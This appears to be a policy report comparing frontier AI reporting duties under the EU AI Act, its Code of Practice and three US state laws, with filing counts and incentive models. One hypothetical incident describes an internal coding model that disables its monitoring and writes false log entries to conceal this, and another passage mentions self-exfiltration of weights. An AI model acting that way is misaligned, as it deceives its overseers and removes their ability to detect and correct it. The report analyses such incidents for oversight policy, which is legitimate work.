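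The Act describes most of the risk duties in general terms. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission that it meets them in another adequate way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

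That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They send the AI Office three kinds of document:

- *Safety framework*: the AI Office receives it, without redactions, within five business days of the company adopting or updating it. The company must assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed it.
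- *Model report*: the AI Office receives it by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. For its most capable models, it sends an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.
- *Incident report*: the first report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

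Signatories publish a shortened framework and model report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU therefore relies mainly on a regulator to read confidential documents, while the American states rely more on the public to read redacted ones.

The AI Office also has the strongest investigative powers. It can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a problem (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. A developer that ranked its overseers by the fines they can impose would put the AI Office far ahead of the states.

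EU lawmakers have since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the package postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, effective December 2, 2026. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on schedule.

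Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of discussion. The European Commission (2026) says the AI Office received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them during the year before its powers began. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" afterward. Those powers began in August, however, and the office now "can compel" a provider that refuses to talk, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) puts it.

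### What developers have only promised

The summit commitments, the Hiroshima framework and the British and American testing arrangements are formally voluntary, and a developer that leaves one of them pays no fine.

The most influential promises were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. If details were too sensitive to publish, they would share them with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

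California and New York have since made part of this promise a legal duty. Both legislatures found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. A large developer can no longer drop its framework, but it can still raise its own risk thresholds if it publishes the change and a justification. The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous remains voluntary unless the developer writes it into its framework, in which case the attorney general can enforce it.

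The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a questionnaire in February 2025 to track how organizations apply the code. The questionnaire's seven sections cover topics such as risk evaluation, security, labeling AI-generated content, and safety research. Twenty organizations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them.

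Later summits have added little to developers' reporting on severe risks. The Paris summit produced a general declaration, which the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Both could be useful, but an overseer cannot learn from either whether a particular model is dangerous.

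In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release. It receives access to a model instead of a standard report, so it can look for problems that the developer did not think to describe. It cannot demand access or block a release. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a bill to create an AI authority, but without government backing.

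US federal testing is harder to classify. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described these events and concluded that the result works like licensing.

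Developers might therefore not feel free to break a promise of pre-release access. It is unclear how much paperwork that access involves because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November.

A voluntary statement can also have legal consequences. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Neither law limits this prohibition to official filings, so a large developer that misdescribed its safeguards in its voluntary answers to the OECD could apparently face a penalty in California or New York.

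### One developer's filings in 2028

The number of reports a developer owes depends on how often one document can serve several overseers. Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and every arrangement covers it. In 2028, the first year all the Illinois duties apply, it releases two models. Thieves also copy a model's weights and someone dies as a result, a single incident that every law requires the developer to report.

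The count below assumes that the developer makes one material change to its framework during the year, resolves the incident within four weeks, and completes its first Illinois audit before the end of the year. It also assumes that the developer releases each model less than six months after the one before, and that each is more capable than the last, so no six-month update falls due. Two versions of a document that differ only in their redactions count as one.

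| Document | Number | Authorities that receive it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated safety framework | 1 | AI Office | Yes |
| State transparency reports | 2 | None directly | Yes |
| EU notices of new models | 2 | AI Office | No |
| EU model reports | 2 | AI Office | No |
| EU summaries of training content | 2 | None directly | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | 4 | California, New York | No |
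| State incident report | 1 | California, New York, Illinois | No |
| EU incident reports, first and final | 2 | AI Office | No |
| Illinois audit report and summary | 2 | Illinois emergency agency and attorney general | Yes |
| New York disclosure statement | 1 | New York | No |
| **Total** | **19** | **5 different authorities** | **7 published** |

The developer must by law produce 19 distinct documents for five authorities: the EU's AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's DIGIT, and the emergency agency and attorney general in Illinois. If it wrote separate documents for each law, it would need 32. Most of the reduction comes from the framework and the transparency reports, because a single page on the developer's website satisfies all three states.

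Some documents go to more than one authority, so the 19 documents require 23 deliveries. The AI Office receives seven, New York six, California five, the Illinois emergency agency three and the Illinois attorney general two. Internal-use summaries account for eight of the 23. Also sending them to Illinois would add four deliveries but no new documents.

The count includes the New York disclosure statement because of its timing. Developers register between November 10, 2026 and January 1, 2027, so if the two-year period runs from the filing date, nearly all of them must renew before the end of 2028.

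The promises add the OECD, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US federal government as recipients. They add one document, the answers to the OECD's questionnaire, bringing the totals to 20 documents and eight recipients. The UK and US governments also get access to both models before release, and providing it may take more of the developer's time than many of the documents do.

The total depends on how often a developer releases models. Each additional model requires a transparency report, a notice to the Commission, an EU model report and a summary of training content, so a developer with six releases would owe about 35 documents by law instead of 19. A slow investigation also adds reports. If the developer took six months to resolve the theft, it would send the AI Office roughly six updates between its first report and its last.

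The documents also take very different amounts of work. Someone in the legal department could complete the New York disclosure statement in an afternoon, while an EU model report draws on months of testing by the developer's safety researchers.

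## Where the duties repeat one another and where they conflict

The agency studies suggest that the number of reports a developer owes matters less than whether the requirements behind them conflict. Very few currently do, because the three states mostly require the same things and most EU requirements are additional. The clearest conflict comes from a US export order of June 2026, which is separate from the reporting laws.

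### Four kinds of overlap

Demands conflict only when a developer cannot fully meet them all, so a strict rule does not conflict with a lax one on the same subject. By this test, the demands on frontier developers fall into four kinds:

- *The same demand made twice*: California, New York and Illinois require transparency reports with the same contents. One web page can satisfy all three, provided its risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.
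- *Compatible but different demands*: the EU Code has signatories assess whether a model could manipulate people harmfully. No state law requires or forbids this, so the developer has extra work but no dilemma.
- *Demands that compete only for time*: New York and Illinois want an incident report within 72 hours, when the engineers who understand the incident may still be trying to stop it.
- *Demands that cannot all be fully met*: the US government can bar foreigners from using a model, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to it. A developer under both orders would have to disobey one.

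Repetition adds almost no work for a developer when several authorities accept the same document, and a little more when each has its own form. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes a version of New York's disclosure statement, with the same questions about owners and contacts, but a large developer must renew it every year instead of every two. Illinois also requires quarterly summaries on internal use, as California and New York do. For the developer in the 2028 example, these duties raise the number of legally required documents from 19 to 20 and the number of deliveries from 23 to 28.

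New York and Illinois both describe their duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws. Neither state excuses a developer because it has already given another government the same information, except under a provision for designated federal rules.

### Why the laws look alike

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for the developer to write a safety framework, assess its models' risks, take steps to reduce them, and publish the framework in at least a redacted or summarized form. All but Anthropic's proposal also require security measures, such as protecting model weights. CSIS describes the frameworks as agreeing on how to govern frontier models but differing on what to govern.

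This overlap is good evidence that the demands are compatible, but weaker evidence that they are sound. Only three of the six state bills have become law, and of the nine frameworks, one is an industry proposal and another is a set of company promises. CSIS finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while the modest ones, which resemble what companies were already doing, passed.

Some of the same people also worked on several of the texts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and an influential report for California's governor. The nine frameworks are therefore not nine independent judgments. CSIS itself calls the shared measures a minimum that the parties could accept.

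Phillips-Robins and Singer made a similar argument about the states in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Carnegie Endowment, February 2026). New York copied much of California's text, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. They concluded that developers were "not yet facing the substantial additional compliance burden" that supporters of a federal override had predicted.

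Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's bill closer to California's law, partly by dropping the bill's most demanding rule. The version the legislature first passed barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. It also covered more kinds of incident and set higher fines. The ban would not have conflicted with California's law, since a developer could have obeyed both by holding a model back, but it would have given New York a say over releases.

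The Carnegie judgment covers two states and predates Illinois's law. It still looks right for the states, because Illinois used what Davis Wright Tremaine calls the same core regulatory template and added only one large requirement, an audit. The judgment does not extend to the EU. Phillips-Robins and Singer also note that neither California's law nor New York's explains how officials should analyze the reports they receive, so the burden on developers may be low partly because overseers ask few questions.

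Small differences in wording remain. California requires a safety framework that describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck suggests that the change of verb may make no practical difference, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reads New York's law as requiring a more detailed framework. A developer can avoid the question by writing one framework detailed enough for New York and using it everywhere.

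### Where the EU and the states differ

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the states'. CSIS counts three models above the states' threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026. The count of three is probably too low, because developers seldom disclose how much compute they use. CSIS infers from this count that the states' stricter duties would reach only OpenAI and xAI, but METR also names Google and Anthropic among the companies that these laws govern.

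A developer between the two thresholds is subject to EU law but to no state law, so it faces no overlap between the two. Such developers may become more common. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to update the threshold.

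The risks overlap more than the thresholds do. The states cover three of the four risks in the EU Code, leaving out harmful manipulation, and add serious crimes, such as murder or extortion, that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. They cover cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without such oversight, while the Code covers cyber offense generally, which would include helping a human hacker.

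Definitions of harm differ more. The states' definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties and very large property damage, while the EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment. If a model's bad medical advice killed one person, a signatory to the Code might have to report the death within 10 days. No state would require a report, because the death fits none of their four kinds of incident.

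These differences add work without creating conflict. A developer can test for every risk on either list and keep its records for the longest period any law requires. It can also file by the earliest deadline, though it has to identify that deadline correctly. CSIS lists the Illinois deadline for most incidents as 15 days, but the act sets it at 72 hours.

### A theft that injures nobody

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, and the developer discovers the theft on March 3. Nobody has suffered any injury.

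AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury." New York and Illinois use the same words. The laws also count harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if the model itself does something, such as help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Copying by human thieves does not qualify, even if the weights are worth billions of dollars, so the developer appears to owe no state a report if no one is killed or injured.

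The states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not close this gap, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of model weights counts as one only after it has hurt someone. Read literally, these laws would not require a developer that knew terrorists had its weights to warn anyone until someone was injured.

The EU Code treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of disrupted infrastructure, where the reporting period starts once the company is aware of the incident and reasonably suspects that its model caused it. If the same approach applies to a breach, the AI Office should receive the report by March 8.

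The two sides also require different amounts of detail. The states' incident forms require a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an EU report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the root cause and the company's corrective actions. The four-weekly updates could continue for a long time after a theft, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

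A developer that has not signed the Code has no five-day deadline. The AI Act requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it is less certain that this duty covers a model theft that has harmed nobody. Recital 115 of the Act mentions model theft among the threats that a company's cybersecurity should address, separately from its sentence on reporting incidents.

Suppose someone uses the stolen model in an attack that injures one person, and the developer learns of this on July 12. If the injury resulted from the theft, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. The developer should report it to New York and Illinois by July 15 and to California by July 27, more than four months after reporting the theft to Brussels.

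A developer could be answerable to the states sooner because of its own safety framework, which must describe how it secures the weights of unreleased models. If the framework promised a particular protection and thieves got in because the developer had not installed it, the developer broke its framework, and a state that found out could fine it.

### A model that deceives its developer

In the second incident, a developer uses a new model as a coding assistant inside the company. On June 1 an engineer notices gaps in the assistant's activity logs. On June 5 the engineer's team finds that the model switched off its monitoring and wrote false entries to hide this. On June 12 the safety team concludes that the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

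All three state laws define this incident the same way. By June 5 the developer knew that the model had deceived it, outside any test, to get around monitoring. The developer also has to judge whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the deadlines depend on when it does so or should have done so.

In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the facts known on June 5 are enough, the report is due on June 8. New York has the same trigger and a second one, the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. The act joins the two with "or" and does not specify which controls, so a developer that made its determination on June 12 might argue that it had until June 15. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which could mean June 20 or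 June 27, depending on which date counts as the discovery.

A careful developer would send all three states the same report by June 8. If it told Illinois that day that it reasonably believed an incident had occurred, it could hardly tell California that it discovered the incident later. An early report may contain mistakes, but the states accept amended reports, and their rules against misleading statements exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. However, a developer that avoids investigating the gaps in its logs has less to report, because it may never learn the facts that trigger the reporting deadlines.

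The EU Code may not require an incident report. The reportable incidents that METR lists are harms or serious cybersecurity breaches, and this deception has harmed nobody. The deception would be reportable if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, or perhaps if switching off the monitoring counted as a serious breach. Otherwise, the AI Office would probably learn of it later from the model report, because signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model and explain why they consider that risk acceptable.

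The table compares the two incidents. The summit commitments and the testing agreements set no reporting deadline for either one.

| Regime | Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Model deceives its developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report unless injury follows | 15 days from discovery |
| New York | No report unless injury follows | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
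| Illinois | No report unless injury follows | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| EU Code | 5 days, then updates and a final report | Probably no incident report |
| EU AI Act, for companies that have not signed | Without undue delay, if the theft counts as serious | Without undue delay, if the deception counts as serious |

The developer must report the theft to the EU and the deception to the states, but it does not have to report either incident to both. In these two cases, the laws create more gaps than duplicate work.

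### Testing for real conflict

A developer can satisfy both the states' demand for publication and the EU's reliance on confidential documents by preparing a public version and a confidential one, even though these requirements seem the most likely to conflict. The AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict what officials do with a company's information, and the Code does not stop the company from publishing more.

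The state laws let developers redact material to comply with "any federal or state law" but do not mention foreign law. If an EU law prohibited publishing something that California required, the developer would need another ground for redacting it, such as protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity. This conflict is unlikely to arise often, because one of these grounds would usually be available and the states require only summaries of risk assessments.

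The states' fines for breaking a framework also encourage companies to make vague promises, while other requirements push them to be specific. New York calls for detail, and the EU Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework that defines levels of risk, justifies which ones the company accepts and estimates when its models will reach the next level.

The Code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. If a developer puts that figure in its published framework and then allows its evaluators only ten when a competitor releases a model, it has broken its framework and could face a state fine. A promise of "adequate time" would make a violation much harder for a state to prove, but the AI Office could ask what the phrase means.

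This is a conflict of incentives, since a developer can satisfy everyone by making specific promises and keeping them. It can also change a promise before breaking it, and because the states allow 30 days to publish the change, the public may hear about it only after the developer has acted on it. The EU makes this harder by requiring the framework to remain state of the art and the developer to explain what changed in each update and why.

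A developer might respond by confidentially giving the AI Office a precise framework and publishing a looser one on its website. It is unclear whether this would protect the developer from state fines. The states define a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so a court could decide that the confidential version counts too. Either way, the public would be worse off because it would see only the looser version.

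The third candidate pairs Illinois's audit with the EU's requirement that a company justify the risks it accepts. METR explains that the audit is procedural and does not cover whether the developer's models are safe. The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and to use that judgment in deciding whether to proceed, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition of the text.

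A developer could pass the audit and still fail to persuade the AI Office. That would be awkward but not contradictory, because the two would have answered different questions. The reverse is more troublesome. If a developer replaced a weak safety test with a better one but forgot to amend its framework, the AI Office might approve while the auditor recorded a deviation. Illinois partly allows for this, since the auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially complied" and must include the reason for any material deviation.

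None of these possible conflicts makes it impossible for a developer to comply with every law. The American export order of June 12, 2026 comes closer. CSIS reports that it blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models. If the AI Office had demanded access to one of them, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments by redacting a document or preparing a second version. Withdrawing the model from Europe might not have helped either, if the AI Office wanted to examine it because of something it had already done there. This conflict did not arise, because the models became available again a month before the AI Office's powers began.

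In Koppell's terms, the states' publication rules require transparency and their fines impose liability. Illinois's audit and the EU's demand for a justified decision both concern responsibility, Illinois's to the developer's own rules and the EU's to the state of the art. Responsiveness plays the smallest part in these laws, since developers already have commercial reasons to give customers what they want. Developers can mostly satisfy these different meanings of accountability with separate documents, although Koppell expected the differences to cause conflict. The sharpest conflict involves only controllability, when two governments both claim the right to direct what happens to the same model. The dispute over who should control ICANN was also about controllability.

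### What would increase conflict

A developer with competent lawyers can currently comply with all the reporting laws at once, though it may have to work quickly. This would change if more overseers began giving developers orders, as the AI Office already can, instead of only requiring information. A company can write several versions of a report, but it cannot both release a model and withhold it, so another export order or a New York law limiting computing power would add more conflict than several new reporting requirements.

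The state laws could also diverge. New York's DIGIT can add reporting requirements by rule, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change who counts as a frontier developer. Even without new rules, officials and courts in the three states could interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" differently. This would probably add work for developers rather than impose conflicting duties, since they could usually follow the strictest interpretation.

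More state laws would probably have a similar effect. Massachusetts is considering a bill with the same thresholds as California's law. Michigan's bill would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents, but would require outside audits and cover some cheaper models.

Lenient enforcement may be hiding some conflict between the duties. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promised to treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code immediately after signing as acting in good faith. Such a developer could put off choosing between a specific framework and a safely vague one. It has less room to delay now that the AI Office can impose fines, and in 2028 Illinois's auditors will start comparing frameworks with companies' internal records.

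## How reporting to many bodies can draw effort away from reducing risk

Having to report to many overseers may lead a developer to do less to reduce risk, even if it can satisfy all of them. Reporting takes time that safety staff could have spent on other work. It can also mean that the developer gains more from documenting a model well than from making it safer. Both effects can occur even when overseers agree, so they could arise under developers' current duties, which are mostly compatible.

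Scholars of public administration describe the general problem as a trade-off between integrity and efficiency. *Loss of Balance* (Flinders, 2023) explains that regular reporting, audits and the threat of sanctions can hinder innovation, flexibility and long-term planning. How much harm another report would do, and whether merging it with an existing one would help, depends on whether the problem is the time reporting takes or the incentives it creates.

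### The hours that filings take

Economists would distinguish the transaction costs of reporting to many bodies from the opportunity cost. Transaction costs are the costs of dealing with other parties, in this case finding out which laws apply, comparing their definitions, fitting the same facts into different forms and answering follow-up questions. The opportunity cost is the value of what the staff would otherwise have done. A lawyer's hour may cost the company as much in salary as a safety researcher's, but only the researcher's hour is likely to be taken from work on the model's risks.

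Suppose, for illustration, that a safety team has 1,000 hours to spend on each release and five overseers each want a filing. Each filing takes 120 hours of work that the team would not otherwise have done. If the team writes every filing separately, the five take 5 × 120 = 600 hours and leave 400 for everything else.

If the team can reuse 80 percent of the first filing in each later one, each later filing takes 24 hours, and the total is 120 × (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 216 hours. The developer has five overseers in both cases, so the saving depends entirely on how similar their demands are.

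| Share of each later filing that the team can reuse | Hours for five filings | Share of the team's 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 12% |
| 80% | 216 | 22% |
| 30% | 456 | 46% |
| None | 600 | 60% |

Frontier developers probably span most of this range. The transparency report that all three states accept belongs near the top of the table, but a team that has finished one still has to write most of its EU model report.

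Some of the 216 hours may themselves reduce risk. Suppose the developer spends 40 of them on a test it runs only because an overseer requires it, and the test reveals a weakness that the developer then fixes. That leaves 176 hours of work done only to satisfy overseers. But a required test can also be a poor use of time if it displaces a better one the team had planned.

It is easy to overestimate the hours a reporting duty adds by counting work that developers already do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report how their internal models score on benchmarks such as RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research engineering. Such benchmarks are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. But developers already report these scores as standard practice when they release a model, so for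 those models the duty would add little more than the time needed to copy the scores.

An hour spent on reporting can also do more harm during an incident than at other times, as when a report is due within 72 hours. Industry representatives told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, that senior leaders and employees in crucial positions divide their time between resolving a cyberattack and reporting it (*Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2025).

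AI could considerably reduce the hours spent on reporting. *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (Healey and Pearl, 2026) argues that AI can cut much of the "harmonization tax", their name for the cost of compliance tasks that do little for security. Healey and Pearl expect the largest savings where rules are duplicative or burdensome. Frontier developers should be among the first to benefit, since they build the tools. However, staff who leave the drafting to a model may miss problems they would have noticed while writing the report themselves.

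### What overseers reward

A developer that saves time on its filings will not necessarily spend that time on safety. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that when an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them, rewarding the measurable work can draw effort away from the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly, because the harm comes from neglecting what the tests leave out.

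In a simple version with two tasks, the employer benefits from rewarding the measurable one only if B₁ − kB₂ is positive. B₁ is the employer's gain from one more unit of measurable work, B₂ is its gain from one more unit of unmeasurable work, and k is the amount of unmeasurable work that each extra unit of measurable work displaces.

Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 1 and an extra hour on creative thinking is worth 3. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of creative thinking, its net value is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The employer would do better to pay a flat salary than to offer any bonus for test scores.

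Similarly, an overseer can easily see whether a model report arrived on time, covers every topic and goes into detail, but will find it much harder to tell how far the developer has lowered the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker has only one employer. A simple extension, again with illustrative numbers, shows how the rewards from several overseers could add up. A developer has 100 units of effort to split between filings, f, and risk reduction, r. It chooses the split that maximizes

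n√f + 4√r

where n is the number of overseers who reward good filings, for example by asking fewer questions or being less likely to seek a fine. The 4 stands for the developer's own reasons to reduce risk, such as protecting its reputation, which together count four times as much as one overseer's approval. The square roots mean that the first units of effort on either task achieve more than later ones.

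At the best split, the developer gains nothing by moving a little effort from one task to the other. This happens when n/√f = 4/√r, so r/f = (4/n)². With one overseer, the developer puts 16 times as much effort into risk reduction as into filings. With four, it divides its effort equally between them.

| What the overseers reward | Effort on filings | Effort on risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One rewards filings | 6 | 94 |
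| Two reward filings | 20 | 80 |
| Four reward filings | 50 | 50 |
| Two reward filings and two reward risk reduction | 10 | 90 |

In the first three rows, the developer's concern about risk stays the same, and every overseer may sincerely want a safer model. The developer does less to reduce risk only because filings have become worth more to it.

Sharing documents saves hours but doesn't change this incentive. The calculation already assumes that one set of filings serves every overseer, since they all reward the same effort, f. With four overseers, the developer would use half of any hours it saved to improve the filings.

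Sharing a document could even strengthen the incentive, because all four overseers would reward any improvement to it. If each overseer instead rewarded a separate document and ignored the other three, the developer would spend 5 units on each document and 80 on risk reduction, compared with 50 on risk reduction when they share one. This is not a good argument for separate documents, because in practice each one takes a minimum number of hours, however little the developer cares about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) called harmonization across jurisdictions critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers. Common forms would lighten that burden by reducing the hours, but they would not change what overseers reward.

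Changing what the overseers reward has a larger effect. If two of the four reward risk reduction instead of filings, the developer maximizes 2√f + 6√r, and r rises from 50 to 90. Most of this gain comes from ending their rewards for filings, which alone would raise r to 80. Their new rewards for risk reduction add the other 10.

This is encouraging because risk reduction is hard to measure, and an overseer may have no reliable way to reward it. It could still help by giving no credit for length and polish. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about employers, who can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks.

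Overseers may find this hard to do, though. Officials would seldom be blamed for asking for too much detail, but they could look careless after an accident if they had asked for less. When Flinders first argued, in 2011, that accountability could become excessive, Philip Tetlock replied that well-meaning calls for proportion would not curb the behavior that caused the excess.

### Where the model fails

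The calculation is biased against oversight. It implies that a developer with no overseers would devote all 100 units to reducing risk, which is hard to believe of a company competing to release its next model. It also holds total effort fixed, although overseers may persuade a company to put more effort into safety overall. A few participants in GAO's 2025 panels said it was difficult to get executives to invest in cybersecurity before federal rules existed. A developer with four overseers would have to raise its total effort from 100 units to about 188 to put as much into reducing risk as it did with one.

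The square root also doesn't fit a filing with a pass mark. A polished version of New York's disclosure statement, for example, earns no more credit than a plain one. Suppose filings need 10 units of effort to pass and earn no credit for effort beyond that. The developer then spends 10 units on them and 90 on risk reduction, whether one overseer or four apply that pass mark.

Much of what the US states require probably works this way, since their laws list what a report must contain and few officials have a duty to assess its quality. The EU's AI Office has more discretion to find a model report inadequate. A developer that does not know what standard its report must meet may write far more than it needs to.

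Developers can also hire more people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should make each task one person's responsibility, and should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer that followed this advice would have a separate team prepare its filings and let its safety researchers concentrate on the models.

The largest developers can afford such a team, but the GAO panels said that small organizations often lack compliance staff. Even a large team would have to keep asking the researchers what their tests showed, and a company cannot quickly hire more people who understand the risks of its newest model. Separating reporting from research also makes it less likely that writing a report will change a researcher's mind.

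The most important exception is that writing a report can reveal a risk. A researcher who has to explain why a safeguard works may discover that it does not. Work on the report then makes reducing risk easier instead of drawing effort away from it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, k becomes negative, which strengthens the case for rewarding the measurable task.

Outside scrutiny has revealed such weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein had access to the systems themselves, much more than a reader of filings gets. A filing seems more likely to reveal weaknesses if the developer has to run a new test or write a reasoned argument for it than if the developer has to put existing information in a new format.

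This exception does little to justify duplicate reports. Writing the first report on a model may well teach its authors something, but repeating its contents under different headings probably will not. A second overseer is more useful if it asks a new question.

### Evidence from banks and other regulated industries

Cybersecurity is a good comparison because US companies report on it to many agencies at once. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) identified 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Eighty of them contain reporting requirements, at least 125 in total: 48 for incidents, 52 for security plans and other technical information, and 25 for reviews and audits.

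GAO calls many of these requirements "potentially duplicative", but no company is subject to all of them. For example, the seven regulations GAO counts that require security plans in transportation cover different modes, such as shipping, aviation and rail. Banks face more actual overlap. Warren (2024), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity by Eliminating Inconsistent Regulations*, told Congress that eight separate incident-reporting requirements applied to financial institutions, citing a 2023 federal review.

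Pat Warren was speaking for the Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group for large banks that also produced many of the figures on compliance time. The group gave banking regulators more of these figures in a letter, *Regulatory Publication and Review* (2024). GAO is not an advocacy group, but it also relied on what regulated organizations told it, both in its 2025 panels and in an earlier survey of state governments, *Cybersecurity* (2020).

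| Source | Who answered | What they reported | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | "Several" large financial institutions | Cyber teams spend over 70% of their time on compliance; their security chiefs spend 30% to 50% | Time |
| Bank Policy Institute | Member banks | Security chiefs spend 50% of their time on compliance, management teams 42% and boards 44% | Time |
| GAO, 2025 panels | 12 industry representatives | Two to four said compliance takes upwards of 50% of their staff's time | Opinions and estimates of time |
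| GAO, 2020 survey | Security chiefs of the 50 states | Differing federal rules cost time and money and could detract from security | Opinions |

According to all of these sources, compliance takes up a great deal of skilled people's time. None of them reports whether the organizations that spent the most time on it had more or fewer breaches.

The figures for banks are also weaker evidence about overlap than the percentages suggest, because they cover all compliance work, including work for a single regulator. Warren reported that 25 percent of the requests banks received during examinations were duplicates or similar in scope. If such requests took a quarter of all compliance time, eliminating them would reduce a cyber team's compliance work from 70 percent of its time to about 53 percent. That would be a large reduction, but compliance would still take more than half the team's time.

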